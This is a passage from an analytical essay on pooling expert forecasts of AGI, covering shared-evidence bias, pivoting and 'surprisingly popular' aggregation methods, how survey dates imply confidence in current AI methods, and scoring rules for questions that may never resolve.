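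However, the panelists clearly weren't all copying one another. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2030, while another quarter gave no more than about 10%. They interpreted the same evidence differently. Optimists cited rising scores on FrontierMath, while some sceptics cited the fact that AI systems had solved less than 10% of the problems in its hardest tier. The panelists also disagreed about whether current methods were enough, as experts do about human-level capability. Most of the optimists thought modest improvements to language models would be enough, especially with specialised mathematical software, whereas sceptics often thought a new kind of architecture was needed.

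Both sides were relying on a flawed test, FrontierMath. In June 2026 its developer, the research group Epoch AI, published a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Three months later it declared the hardest tier saturated, meaning AI had become too good for the tier to be a useful measure. The low scores were weaker evidence of what AI would soon be able to do than the sceptics had thought.

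The summary describes how common each argument was with words such as "many" and "frequently", which isn't enough to estimate ρ. LEAP could get closer to an estimate by counting how many panelists relied on each source and checking whether those who cited the same source gave similar forecasts.

### Testing the claim that independent methods agree

Sarma and colleagues point out that expert surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They argue that this consistency across "independent methods" makes the evidence stronger, but say that all the methods have significant limitations.

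The methods are separate but not necessarily independent, since an error in one may make errors in the others more likely. The researchers who answer surveys and the traders who set market prices can all read about the computing-power models, and everyone saw the same AI systems released. If ChatGPT made people too optimistic, for example, it could have shifted both the surveys and the markets.

Suppose that each shift, taken alone, would double the odds that AGI will come earlier than people used to think. Three independent shifts would then raise the probability from 50% to 89%. If all three were reactions to the same news, they should raise it only to 67%.

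Several remarks in the RAND review support this doubt. It says current forecasting draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, recommends bringing in outsiders to challenge shared assumptions, and calls for independent tests of the most influential models. Its authors had the same concern about their own drafting and watched for blind spots that the language models writing the text might share.

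Agreement between forecasting methods is still useful, because it makes an error peculiar to one method a less likely explanation. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts survey moved 13 years earlier. A different mix of respondents might have explained this if it were the only change, but forecasts on Metaculus, which has different users and questions, also moved. Together, these changes are fairly strong evidence that people changed their minds about AGI, and weaker evidence that they were right to.

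Agreement between professions raises the same issue. Murphy and colleagues find that forecasts differ only slightly between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, and few of the differences are statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agree with the experts too. An economist has an independent view of how quickly companies adopt new technology, but probably relies on what computer scientists have written to judge whether neural networks can learn continuously.

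Computing-power models are especially poor support for a forecast of whether current AI methods will reach human-level capability. They project AI progress from trends in chips, investment and training runs, so they largely assume that more computing power is what AI needs.

### Asking what other people will say

Organisers can learn more about shared evidence by asking each forecaster for a meta-prediction, which is a guess of the average forecast that others will give, as well as a forecast. Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (2019) proposed a method called pivoting, which compares people's forecasts with their meta-predictions.

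The method relies on forecasters knowing the shared evidence but not each other's private evidence. Their guesses of others' forecasts therefore depend more on the shared evidence than their own forecasts do. If the average guess is lower than the average forecast, the shared evidence is probably pulling the average forecast down, so the pooled forecast should be higher than that average.

The algebra is short. Suppose that the shared evidence points to s, the true value is θ, and everyone gives their private evidence a weight of w and the shared evidence a weight of 1 − w. In a large crowd, the errors in people's private evidence cancel out, so the average forecast is:

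F = (1 − w)s + wθ

As Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, explains, more forecasters don't solve the problem, because each one brings in s again. When people guess what others will say, they replace the others' private evidence with their own best estimate of θ, which is their forecast. The average guess is therefore:

G = (1 − w)s + wF

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives F − G = w(θ − F), and therefore:

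θ = F + (F − G) / w

For example, suppose a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the flips everyone saw suggested 45%. If people give their private flips a weight of 40%, their average forecast is 55%, and their average guess of what others will forecast is 49%. The formula gives 55 + (55 − 49)/0.4 = 70%, which matches the coin's true rate.

An organiser doesn't usually know w. Palley and Soll's simplest version, the minimal pivot, sets w to 1, its highest possible value, and so makes the smallest correction:

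minimal pivot = F + (F − G) = 2F − G

In the coin example this gives 61%, which is closer than 55% but still too low. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes doubling the correction to get 3F − 2G, which gives 67%. He proves that, within the model, this is the largest fixed correction that can't be expected to do worse than the plain average in a large crowd.

Pivoting can also distinguish the three groups of experts who all said 75%. The table assumes that each expert knows what kind of evidence the others have, and that each piece of private evidence could have pointed just as strongly in the other direction.

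| What the five experts have seen | Right answer | Average guess about the others | Minimal pivot | Extremized by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same paper | 75% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Five separate papers | 99.6% | 56% | 94% | 90% |
| The same impressive results and five separate setbacks | 16% | 85% | 65% | 90% |

The experts who had private setbacks expect their colleagues to be more optimistic than they are themselves, which shows that the shared evidence is more favourable than the private evidence. The minimal pivot lowers the pooled forecast, but not nearly enough, while extremizing raises it.

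### Experiments with pivoting

Palley and Soll tested pivoting with 72 biased coins. They showed all participants the same flips, showed some or all participants extra flips, and asked each to forecast the coin's behaviour and guess the average forecast. The researchers knew exactly what information the participants shared, but nobody knows this about the experts who make AI forecasts. They also tried the method on the prices of groceries in photographs.

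Rilling later compared several methods on these and other data. The table shows the root mean squared error, which measures typical error and gives large misses extra weight. The figures can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Rilling's pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: everyone saw their own extra flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins: some people saw their own extra flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
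| Coins: some people saw the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Basketball: first full round of 64 teams | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The minimal pivot cut the error by 29% when everybody had private flips. When the better-informed people had all seen the same extra flips, it cut the error by only 8%, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. AI research may be closer to the second case, since specialists know more than outsiders but have mostly learned it from the same papers.

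Rilling's pivot beat the plain average in all twelve of his experiments, but most were about coins, calories, prices or general knowledge. Only the basketball questions asked people to forecast events, and the improvement on those was tiny. Pivoting may help less when much of the uncertainty is about things nobody knows yet.

Participants also didn't behave quite as the theory assumes. Their forecasts and their guesses about others' forecasts were both too close to 50%. Palley and Soll suspect that people came in believing that coins are usually fair. As a result, pivoting helped most with coins that were close to fair and least with very biased ones. Extremizing, by contrast, does best when the right answer is close to 0% or 100%.

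Other methods make different use of the same two answers, the forecast and the meta-prediction. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* uses meta-predictions to weight each person's forecast. Peker counts how many forecasts and how many meta-predictions are above the average forecast. If more meta-predictions are, the average is probably too high. He finds that his method does especially well when people disagree strongly and the group is fairly large, as is true of most AI surveys.

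None of these methods can rescue a survey that didn't ask for both answers. The AAAI survey, for instance, offers no probabilities to pivot.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method that does work with votes. Each person answers a yes-or-no question and predicts how many others will say yes. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

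The main example asks people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they expect others to answer. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and historic city in the state. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg vote no, but they expect to be outvoted because they understand why others will get it wrong. The yes voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average prediction for yes is therefore very high, and the actual yes vote is lower. This makes no "surprisingly popular", meaning that it gets more votes than people predicted.

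The general argument compares two possible worlds. Suppose that 60% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so only 60% vote yes. This is less than predicted, so the rule picks no. A majority vote would pick yes in both worlds.

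Asking people how confident they are isn't a reliable substitute. On the Philadelphia question, people on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also construct two questions with the same votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

They tested their rule on 490 yes-or-no items, including questions about US state capitals, general knowledge questions, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and artworks that people priced as above or below $30,000. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that the vote would be close to even.

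The results for art are the most relevant to AI forecasting because they show how a shared assumption can mislead experts. Art professionals know that most works sell for less than $30,000, so they tend to price unfamiliar works low. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by, in effect, lowering the share of the panel needed to classify a work as expensive from 50% to about 25%.

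All these questions already had answers, and someone on the panel could plausibly have known them. But the evidence that would settle whether current AI methods will be enough may not exist yet. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can select only the answer that best fits the evidence people have. For questions about the future, they suggest making this limit explicit by asking which outcome is more likely "given current evidence".

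### What the rule selects on scaling

The 2022 survey of language researchers makes it possible to apply the rule to a question about AI methods, since it collected both opinions and meta-predictions. Respondents considered whether scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve any important problem in their field:

| | Actual share | Average prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
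| Yes | 17% | 47% | −30 points |
| No | 83% | 53% | +30 points |

"No" was much more popular than respondents had predicted, so the rule selects it. Most respondents had also chosen "no", so the rule gives the same answer as the majority vote, unlike in the Philadelphia example. The result also suggests that the doubters weren't a majority repeating an obvious but mistaken answer. If they had been, respondents would have expected "no" to win easily, and a few well-informed supporters of scaling would have made "yes" more popular than predicted.

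Michael and colleagues had respondents choose their predictions from ranges 20 points wide, so the true average must have been between 37% and 57%. Even the low end is far above 17%, so this imprecision doesn't affect the conclusion.

The reason the predictions were wrong matters more, because the rule assumes that the gap between votes and predictions reflects evidence about the question. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of large models may not have represented the views of the field. If enthusiasts for scaling were simply more vocal, on Twitter for example, respondents would have overestimated their numbers whether or not scaling was going to work, and the 30-point surprise would not be evidence about scaling.

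Other answers in the survey support this explanation. Respondents underestimated how many colleagues thought that most research in the field was of dubious value, that private companies had too much influence, and that language AI would need explicit grammatical structure. They seem to have overestimated how happy their colleagues generally were with the field's direction. Respondents who were completely confident in their meta-predictions had the largest average error.

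The question about grammatical structure is a useful check on the rule. Half of the respondents agreed that some important problems would require such structure, at least 12 points more than predicted, so the rule would select "yes". But the leading systems of 2026 handle language very well without explicit grammar. The answer could still be right, because some important problem may turn out to need grammar, but this example gives little reason to trust the rule on questions about AI methods.

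The rule also requires that more people vote yes if yes is correct than if it isn't. This is reasonable for state capitals, since more people will believe that a city is the capital if it really is. For scaling, it requires that researchers in 2022 already had evidence that depended on whether scaling would work. The steady improvement of language models may have given them such evidence. But if the important evidence came later, they might have voted in much the same way whether or not scaling would work, and their votes and predictions would contain almost no information about the answer.

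The people who answered might not be typical, either. Respondents predicted the views of all active researchers in the field, but only about 5% of them took part. The prediction of 47% would have been right for the whole field only if 49% of those who didn't take part agreed with the statement, almost three times the share among those who did. A difference that large seems unlikely, but smaller ones are quite possible.

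Even if the rule worked perfectly, its result would be limited, because the statement was so sweeping and concerned the techniques of mid-2022. The rule also selects an answer without giving it a probability. At most, it can show that, on the evidence available in 2022, scaling the methods of the time was more likely than not to leave at least one important language problem unsolved. Even if so, the methods of 2026 could still be very likely to reach AGI.

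### Shared because it works

One reply to these worries about shared models is that people may use the same model because it is right. Astronomers all use the same theory of gravity to predict eclipses, so their errors are highly correlated, but adding a few people who reject the theory would not improve the predictions.

The reply is correct that experts can have highly correlated errors without having large ones. If each expert is typically off by 2 points and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the average of 475 forecasts will typically be off by about 1 point. If 100 independent forecasters are each typically off by 50 points, their average will typically be off by 5.

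The theory of gravity gained acceptance by predicting a great many eclipses. Scaling laws have also predicted reasonably well how an AI model's training error falls as the model grows. They have no record of predicting when a system will be able to do a surgeon's job, because that hasn't happened. Cotra's model has no record on human-level AI for the same reason. A forecasting model's popularity among forecasters is some evidence for it, since they might have noticed if it were badly wrong. But popularity is much weaker evidence than successful predictions, especially if many forecasters adopted the model because others had.

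Sharing a model is a reason to be less sure of the experts' average forecast, but it doesn't by itself mean that the average is wrong. If nobody knows which way the shared error goes, there is no reason to move the average up or down. For a forecast of a quantity, such as a date, this means keeping the same average and reporting a wider range around it.

A probability has no separate range to widen, so it depends on whether forecasters have already allowed for the model being wrong. Suppose that everyone relies on the same trend. If the trend continues, current methods have a 90% chance of being enough, and if it breaks they have a 20% chance. Someone who gives the trend an 80% chance of continuing should answer:

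0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

If 475 forecasters all say 90% because they forgot that the trend might break, the pooled forecast should be lowered to 76%, and the size of this correction doesn't depend on the number of forecasters. If they had already accounted for a possible break, they would say 76%, and the pool would need no correction.

The pooled forecast of 76% would still be fragile if all 475 forecasts relied on the same trend. If that trend broke, they should all fall to 20%, whereas a group with more varied reasons for saying 76% would have less cause to change its mind. Organisers could find out which kind of group they have by asking respondents for a second forecast that assumes, for example, that METR's measurements stop rising for two years. If nearly everyone's forecast would fall sharply, the pool depends mostly on one trend, however many people contributed to it.

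## What do forecasts of dates imply about current methods?

Organisers of most large surveys ask when human-level AI will arrive, not whether current methods will be enough to build it. The two questions are only loosely related, so forecasters who give the same date can differ widely on whether current methods will be enough. Readers often take an early date to mean that the forecaster expects current methods to be enough, and a late date to mean the opposite.

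### What a date forecast contains

A researcher's probability that AGI will arrive by some year t depends on three other judgements, whether or not the researcher thinks of it that way:

P(by t) = s × F1(t) + (1 − s) × F2(t)

Here s is the probability that current methods are enough to reach AGI. F1(t) is the probability that AGI arrives by year t if they are, and F2(t) is the probability that AGI arrives by year t if it requires a new discovery.

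Rearranging the formula gives s:

s = (P − F2) / (F1 − F2)

Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040, and would give it 90% if current methods were known to be enough. If the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2040 even if current methods fall short, then s, the probability that current methods are enough, is 43%. If that chance is 40%, s is only 20%. Two researchers could therefore give the same answer about 2040 when one is more than twice as confident in current methods as the other.

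F2 is especially hard to estimate, because it depends on how quickly people can find and develop an idea that nobody has had yet. F1 isn't obvious either. Someone who is certain that current methods are enough would also answer 50% for 2040 if they thought companies had only an even chance of building enough chips and power stations by then.

Formal models of AI timelines give very different dates depending on these assumptions. Among the models that Grace and colleagues list, a computing-power model based on comparisons with the brain has a median date of 2052, while an "insight-based" model has a median after the year 3000.

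### How AI Impacts builds its date

The best-known date forecasts come from the AI Impacts surveys, in which each respondent gives three points on a curve of probability over time. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half estimated the probability that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

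Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's points. The curve starts at 0% today and rises smoothly towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers together control how late and how gradual the rise is. Suppose a researcher gives the survey's median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve that reaches 50% after 20 years can reach 10% after 4.9 years and 90% after 53, so it fits these answers well.

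A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, however, so it can match any two points but not always a third. One respondent gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The odds implied by the curve were 777 times the respondent's. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when he replaced them with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the pooled result hardly changed.

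A gamma curve also has to approach 100% eventually, so it can't represent the forecast of someone who thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of never being feasible. And it can't rise quickly, level off and then rise again, as the curve should for a researcher who expects HLMI within ten years if current methods are enough, and not for forty years if they aren't.

In the last step, Grace and colleagues took the plain average of everyone's fitted probabilities for each calendar year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. The 2023 headline date was 2047, but the averaged curve reached 20% in 2031 and 80% only in 2110, so the headline date leaves out a great deal of uncertainty. Adamczewski therefore recommends always reporting two points on the curve instead of one.

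The 95% confidence interval that Grace and colleagues draw around the curve shows how precisely they measured the average opinion, not how much the researchers agree. It is narrow because thousands of people took part. An interval wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole graph.

### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

People give later dates when they have to supply the probabilities themselves. Adamczewski's figures for the unprocessed HLMI answers make this easy to see:

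| What respondents had to estimate | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

Respondents who estimated years put the 50% point 20 years away, while those who estimated probabilities put it 40 years away. After fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues found the same two-to-one ratio, with 17 years for one group and 34 for the other. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to the two versions of the question, so differences between the groups can't plausibly explain the gap.

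Nobody has established why this happens. Asking for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely may push people to assume that it will become likely at some point, whereas people asked for its probability by each of three given years can answer 0% for all of them.

This effect alone would make it hard to work out s. The median answers for 2043, 20 years ahead, are 50% in one version and 30% in the other. Even if we knew that F1 was 90% and F2 was 20%, s would be 43% using the first answer and 14% using the second.

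### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year. An organiser could instead average the years for each probability, such as everyone's 10% year or everyone's 50% year. Statisticians call these years quantiles.

Suppose that half of a panel expects AGI around 2030 and the other half around 2070, and that everyone is about 95% sure that it will arrive within ten years of their own central date. The two methods give:

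| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% date | 2050 | 2050 |
| Chance of arrival between 2040 and 2060 | 2% | 95% |
| 50% date if 52% of the panel expects 2030 | 2039 | 2049 |
| 50% date if 48% of the panel expects 2030 | 2061 | 2051 |

Averaging the years produces a confident forecast of arrival around 2050, which everyone on the panel considers very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities preserves both camps' forecasts, giving about a 50% chance of arrival by 2040 and almost no chance in the following twenty years. But its 50% date is also 2050, so either method could mislead a reader who sees only that date. That date is also unstable, because it moves by 22 years if 4% of the panel switches camps.

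The example follows a general rule. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) shows that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the narrower distribution. This can be an advantage, since averages of probabilities are often too wide. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging quantiles did better on professional forecasters' predictions of economic growth and inflation, whether the average of the probabilities was overconfident or underconfident.

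That result probably doesn't carry over to AGI. Economists who forecast next year's inflation usually differ by a percentage point or so, and the truth may well lie between them. If the two camps in the example disagree about whether current methods are enough, only one of them is right, and there is no reason to expect AGI halfway between their dates.

In this situation, averaging probabilities also has the advantage of reproducing the formula for s. Suppose that everyone in the 2030 camp is sure that current methods are enough, and everyone in the 2070 camp is sure that they aren't. The pooled curve would climb to 50%, stay flat for about twenty years and then climb again. The height of the flat stretch would be the panel's average value of s, so in this special case we could read that average from the whole curve, though not from a single date.

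Adamczewski checked how the researchers' probabilities for HLMI were distributed in particular years and found no strong split into two camps. He did find one for the full automation of labour, where many researchers gave answers near 0% for 2080 and many others gave answers near 100%. The lack of camps on HLMI doesn't mean that researchers agree about methods, because researchers who are unsure about them would give intermediate answers.

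A more basic problem with averaging years in the AI Impacts data is that respondents could type any number, however large. The median answer for when HLMI would be 90% likely was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years. Roughly 850 people answered this version of the question, so a single reply of 400 million years could produce a mean of that size. The geometric mean of odds also fails, because in almost every year many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

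Adamczewski uses the median instead. It gives the same curve whether he takes the median of the probabilities or of the years, though he has very little confidence that it is better than the mean. His headline date is 2073, but mostly because he merges the HLMI answers with those on full automation of labour. He merges them because people who cite the survey tend to pick the earlier date. Of seven academic articles he found that gave either date, six gave only the HLMI date.

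### The latest dates

The newest pooled dates range from 2028 to 2050:

| Source | When people answered | What has to exist | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
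| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | A system that passes a long Turing test and several other tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | A system that passes an easier set of tests, with no robot | August 2028 |

The AI Impacts date comes from Portfolio, and the Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions as of 26 July 2026.

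The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more detailed definition for the LEAP panel. AGI must be a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It also can't cost more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

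The LEAP dates assume that this happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The 2050 date therefore implies a roughly 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and the 50% date would be later without the assumption. AI Impacts' 2042 date instead assumes that science continues without major disruption.

The definitions don't explain how the dates differ. HLMI and the harder Metaculus question both include physical work, which should make their dates later than the date for LEAP's AGI, but they are earlier. LEAP's requirements that the system be on sale and that a majority recognise it would add some delay, but probably not the 18 years between the Metaculus and LEAP expert forecasts. Much of that gap is more likely due to the Metaculus crowd being more optimistic about AI, as 80,000 Hours suspects.

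### What an early date can show

Although a date can't reveal s exactly, a very early one can set a minimum for it. F1 can't be more than 100%, so:

s ≥ (P − F2) / (1 − F2)

The Metaculus forecast gives general AI a 50% chance by October 2032. If F2, the chance that a new approach gets there by then, were only 10%, s would have to be at least 44%. A low F2 is reasonable for a deadline six years away, because it takes time to discover an approach, develop it and train large systems with it, but it is much less reasonable for 2050. If F2 is 50% by 2050, a 50% chance of AGI by that date is compatible with any value of s, including zero.

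The weak point of this argument is that some researchers expect new ideas to arrive quickly. In the October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 23 said AGI already exists and another 45 expected it within five years, based on the percentages Playtech reports. Since 54 said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, at least 19 of those 68 people must have said so too.

Some of the 19 could be people who think AGI already exists and gave inconsistent answers. But if nobody who thinks AGI exists also said that it needs a breakthrough, then all 54 people who said it needs one are among the other 80 respondents. Of those 80, 45 expect AGI within five years, so the overlap is again at least 19. These people expect both the breakthrough and AGI within five years.

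If the Metaculus forecasters thought the same way and put F2 at 40% by 2032, the minimum for s would fall from 44% to 17%. An early date is therefore good evidence of a forecaster's confidence in current methods only if that forecaster expects new methods to take a long time.

### When dates move

Forecasts of human-level AI have moved much earlier over the past decade. The AI Impacts survey date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Grace and colleagues report that this median was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. By July 2026 the median was slightly later, at October 2032.

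The AI Impacts shift is probably a real change of opinion. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022. The organisers recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. In 2023, even the version of the question that produces later dates gave a forecast of 34 years until HLMI, shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

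Still, people can bring a date forward without becoming more confident in current methods. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 36% chance of AGI by 2040:

| | s | F1(2040) | F2(2040) | P(by 2040) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 60% | 20% | 36% |
| Current methods look more likely to be enough | 70% | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Current methods are advancing faster | 40% | 90% | 20% | 48% |
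| New ideas look easier to find | 40% | 60% | 40% | 48% |

All three changes have the same effect on the date forecast. The forecaster could even lose confidence in current methods while expecting AGI sooner. If s fell to 30% while F1 rose to 90% and F2 to 40%, the chance of AGI by 2040 would rise to 55%.

The 2023 survey offers weak evidence about which of these changes took place after ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, about a third of the remaining wait. But Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks in both years, such as folding laundry, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so if they had shortened every forecast by a third, many of the dates would have moved by two or three years. Perhaps ChatGPT persuaded some researchers that less was missing from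 current methods than they had thought, which would affect forecasts for HLMI more than those for folding laundry. People may also choose distant dates more loosely, so that a small change of mood moves those dates by many years.

An extrapolation of past progress can easily be mistaken for a sufficiency forecast. In the same survey, respondents estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward, Grace and colleagues got a median of 19 more years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI. But the past progress included the invention of new methods, such as the transformer. If future progress also depends on inventing new methods at the same rate, human-level AI could arrive on schedule even if the methods of 2023 weren't enough.

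The METR report of November 2026 led some forecasters to bring their dates forward again. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as saying that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, now seems likely in 2027 "after all". METR had measured how fast Anthropic was developing AI. This is mainly evidence about F1, though faster research could also raise F2. Every forecast in the table of latest forecasts predates the report.

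Organisers could find out which of the three judgements had changed by asking for s, a date if current methods are enough, and a date if they aren't. LEAP's standing panel would be well suited to this. In its spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average had risen by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. A similar comparison for s would show whether the same people had become more confident in current methods, which a series of dates alone can't show.

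## How can a forecast be scored when the question may never be settled?

Asking the same panel again shows how its opinions change, but organisers have to compare the forecasts with what happened to learn who was right. The scoring formula shouldn't give anyone a reason to misstate what they think.

### Two scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of q to some event, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For this one forecast, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, or log loss, are:

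Brier score = (q − x)²

log loss = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecast of 90% gets these scores (lower is better):

| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.81 | 2.303 |

The two rules differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, but log loss has no upper limit. Someone who says 99.9% and is wrong gets a log loss of 6.9, and someone who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite loss.

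Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect the best score if they state their true probability. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines. If someone believes p but states q, then:

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

expected score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% but states 90% should expect a score 0.04 worse than if they had stated 70%.

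Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score for LEAP's probability questions, but they warn that large prizes for the top performers can undo the incentive to be honest. Suppose 100 people all believe an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the best score on that single question wins the only prize. If the other 99 say 60%, the remaining person can say 100% and have a 60% chance of winning outright.

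For forecasts of a date, organisers can use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for the forecaster's probability that AGI has arrived by each year. Someone who was certain of 2040 would score 7 if AGI arrived in 2047. LEAP usually asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% points instead and scores each one separately. At the 25% point, an answer that is too high is penalised three times as much per unit as one that is too low, so forecasters minimise their expected penalty by giving the value they believe has a quarter of the probability below it.

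Organisers can start scoring a date forecast before AGI arrives, because each year that ends without AGI settles the question of whether it would arrive by then. Someone who gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 would start to lose points in that year. A forecast of whether current methods are enough to reach AGI can't be scored year by year.

### A "yes" can arrive, but a "no" stays open

If someone builds AGI with the methods of 2026, we will know that those methods were enough. If nobody does, they could still be enough, because developers might only need more chips or more time. If AGI arrived by another route, organisers would probably score the question as "no", although the old methods might have got there a few years later. If AGI never arrives, the question will never be settled.

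Scoring only the forecasts that have settled favours people who said yes. Suppose organisers ask whether existing methods will be enough to reach ten technical goals, and the methods turn out to be enough for five. One forecaster says 90% for every goal, and another says 50%.

| Average Brier score | Says 90% | Says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The five goals that were reached | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| All ten goals | 0.41 | 0.25 |

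The confident forecaster looks far better on the settled questions but is worse overall. If questions can only be settled as "yes", forecasters get the best score by answering 100% to everything.

The bias is smaller but remains if some of the "no" answers settle too. Suppose a true "yes" has an 80% chance of settling while the forecasters are still around, and a true "no" has a 10% chance. For someone who believes 50%, there is a 40% chance that the question settles as "yes" and a 5% chance that it settles as "no". A "yes" therefore makes up 40/45 of the cases that are scored, so this person gets the best expected score by stating 89% instead of their true belief of 50%.

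If organisers knew these chances, they could correct the bias by giving each settled "no" eight times as much weight as each settled "yes", but nobody knows how likely a true "no" is to settle.

### Deadlines

The most common solution is to set a deadline. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* had 107 forecasters and resolved to "no", which it could never have done without the words "in 2025".

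A deadline also changes what people are forecasting. Suppose the question is whether anyone will build AGI with current methods by 2035. With s as the probability that current methods are enough, and F1 as the probability that AGI arrives by the deadline if they are, the answer should be s × F1. Here are two forecasters who give almost the same answer:

| | s | F1(2035) | Answer | s after a "no" in 2035 |
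|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects slow success | 80% | 40% | 32% | 71% |
| Expects success soon or not at all | 35% | 90% | 31.5% | 5% |

Their scores will be nearly identical whatever happens, although one is more than twice as confident in current methods as the other. If the question resolves to "no", the first forecaster has little reason to change their mind, while the second should lose almost all confidence in current methods. The score is therefore a fair test of the combined forecast but provides little information about s.

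A later deadline would bring the answer closer to s, since F1 rises with time. But it would also delay the scores, perhaps until after the forecasters have retired.

### Conditional questions

Organisers can also ask a conditional question, like the Manifold market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer, and cancel it if AGI doesn't arrive by some date.

Cancelling a question may look like the mistake of scoring only settled cases, but it doesn't reward exaggeration. If the condition has a chance c of being met, and the forecaster's probability given the condition is r, then:

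expected score = c × [(q − r)² + r(1 − r)]

The best forecast is still r, however small c is. Scoring only the settled cases goes wrong when the chance of settling depends on whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Here that chance depends only on whether AGI arrives in time, and the forecast is already conditional on that.

The drawback is that r isn't s. AGI is more likely to arrive early if current methods are enough, so assuming an early arrival raises the probability that they are. Suppose a forecaster gives current methods a 50% chance of being enough, with an 80% chance of AGI by 2049 if they are and 30% if they aren't. If AGI does arrive by 2049, the probability that current methods were enough is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15) = 73%. A reader who mistook this for the forecaster's overall probability that current methods are enough would overestimate it by 23 points.

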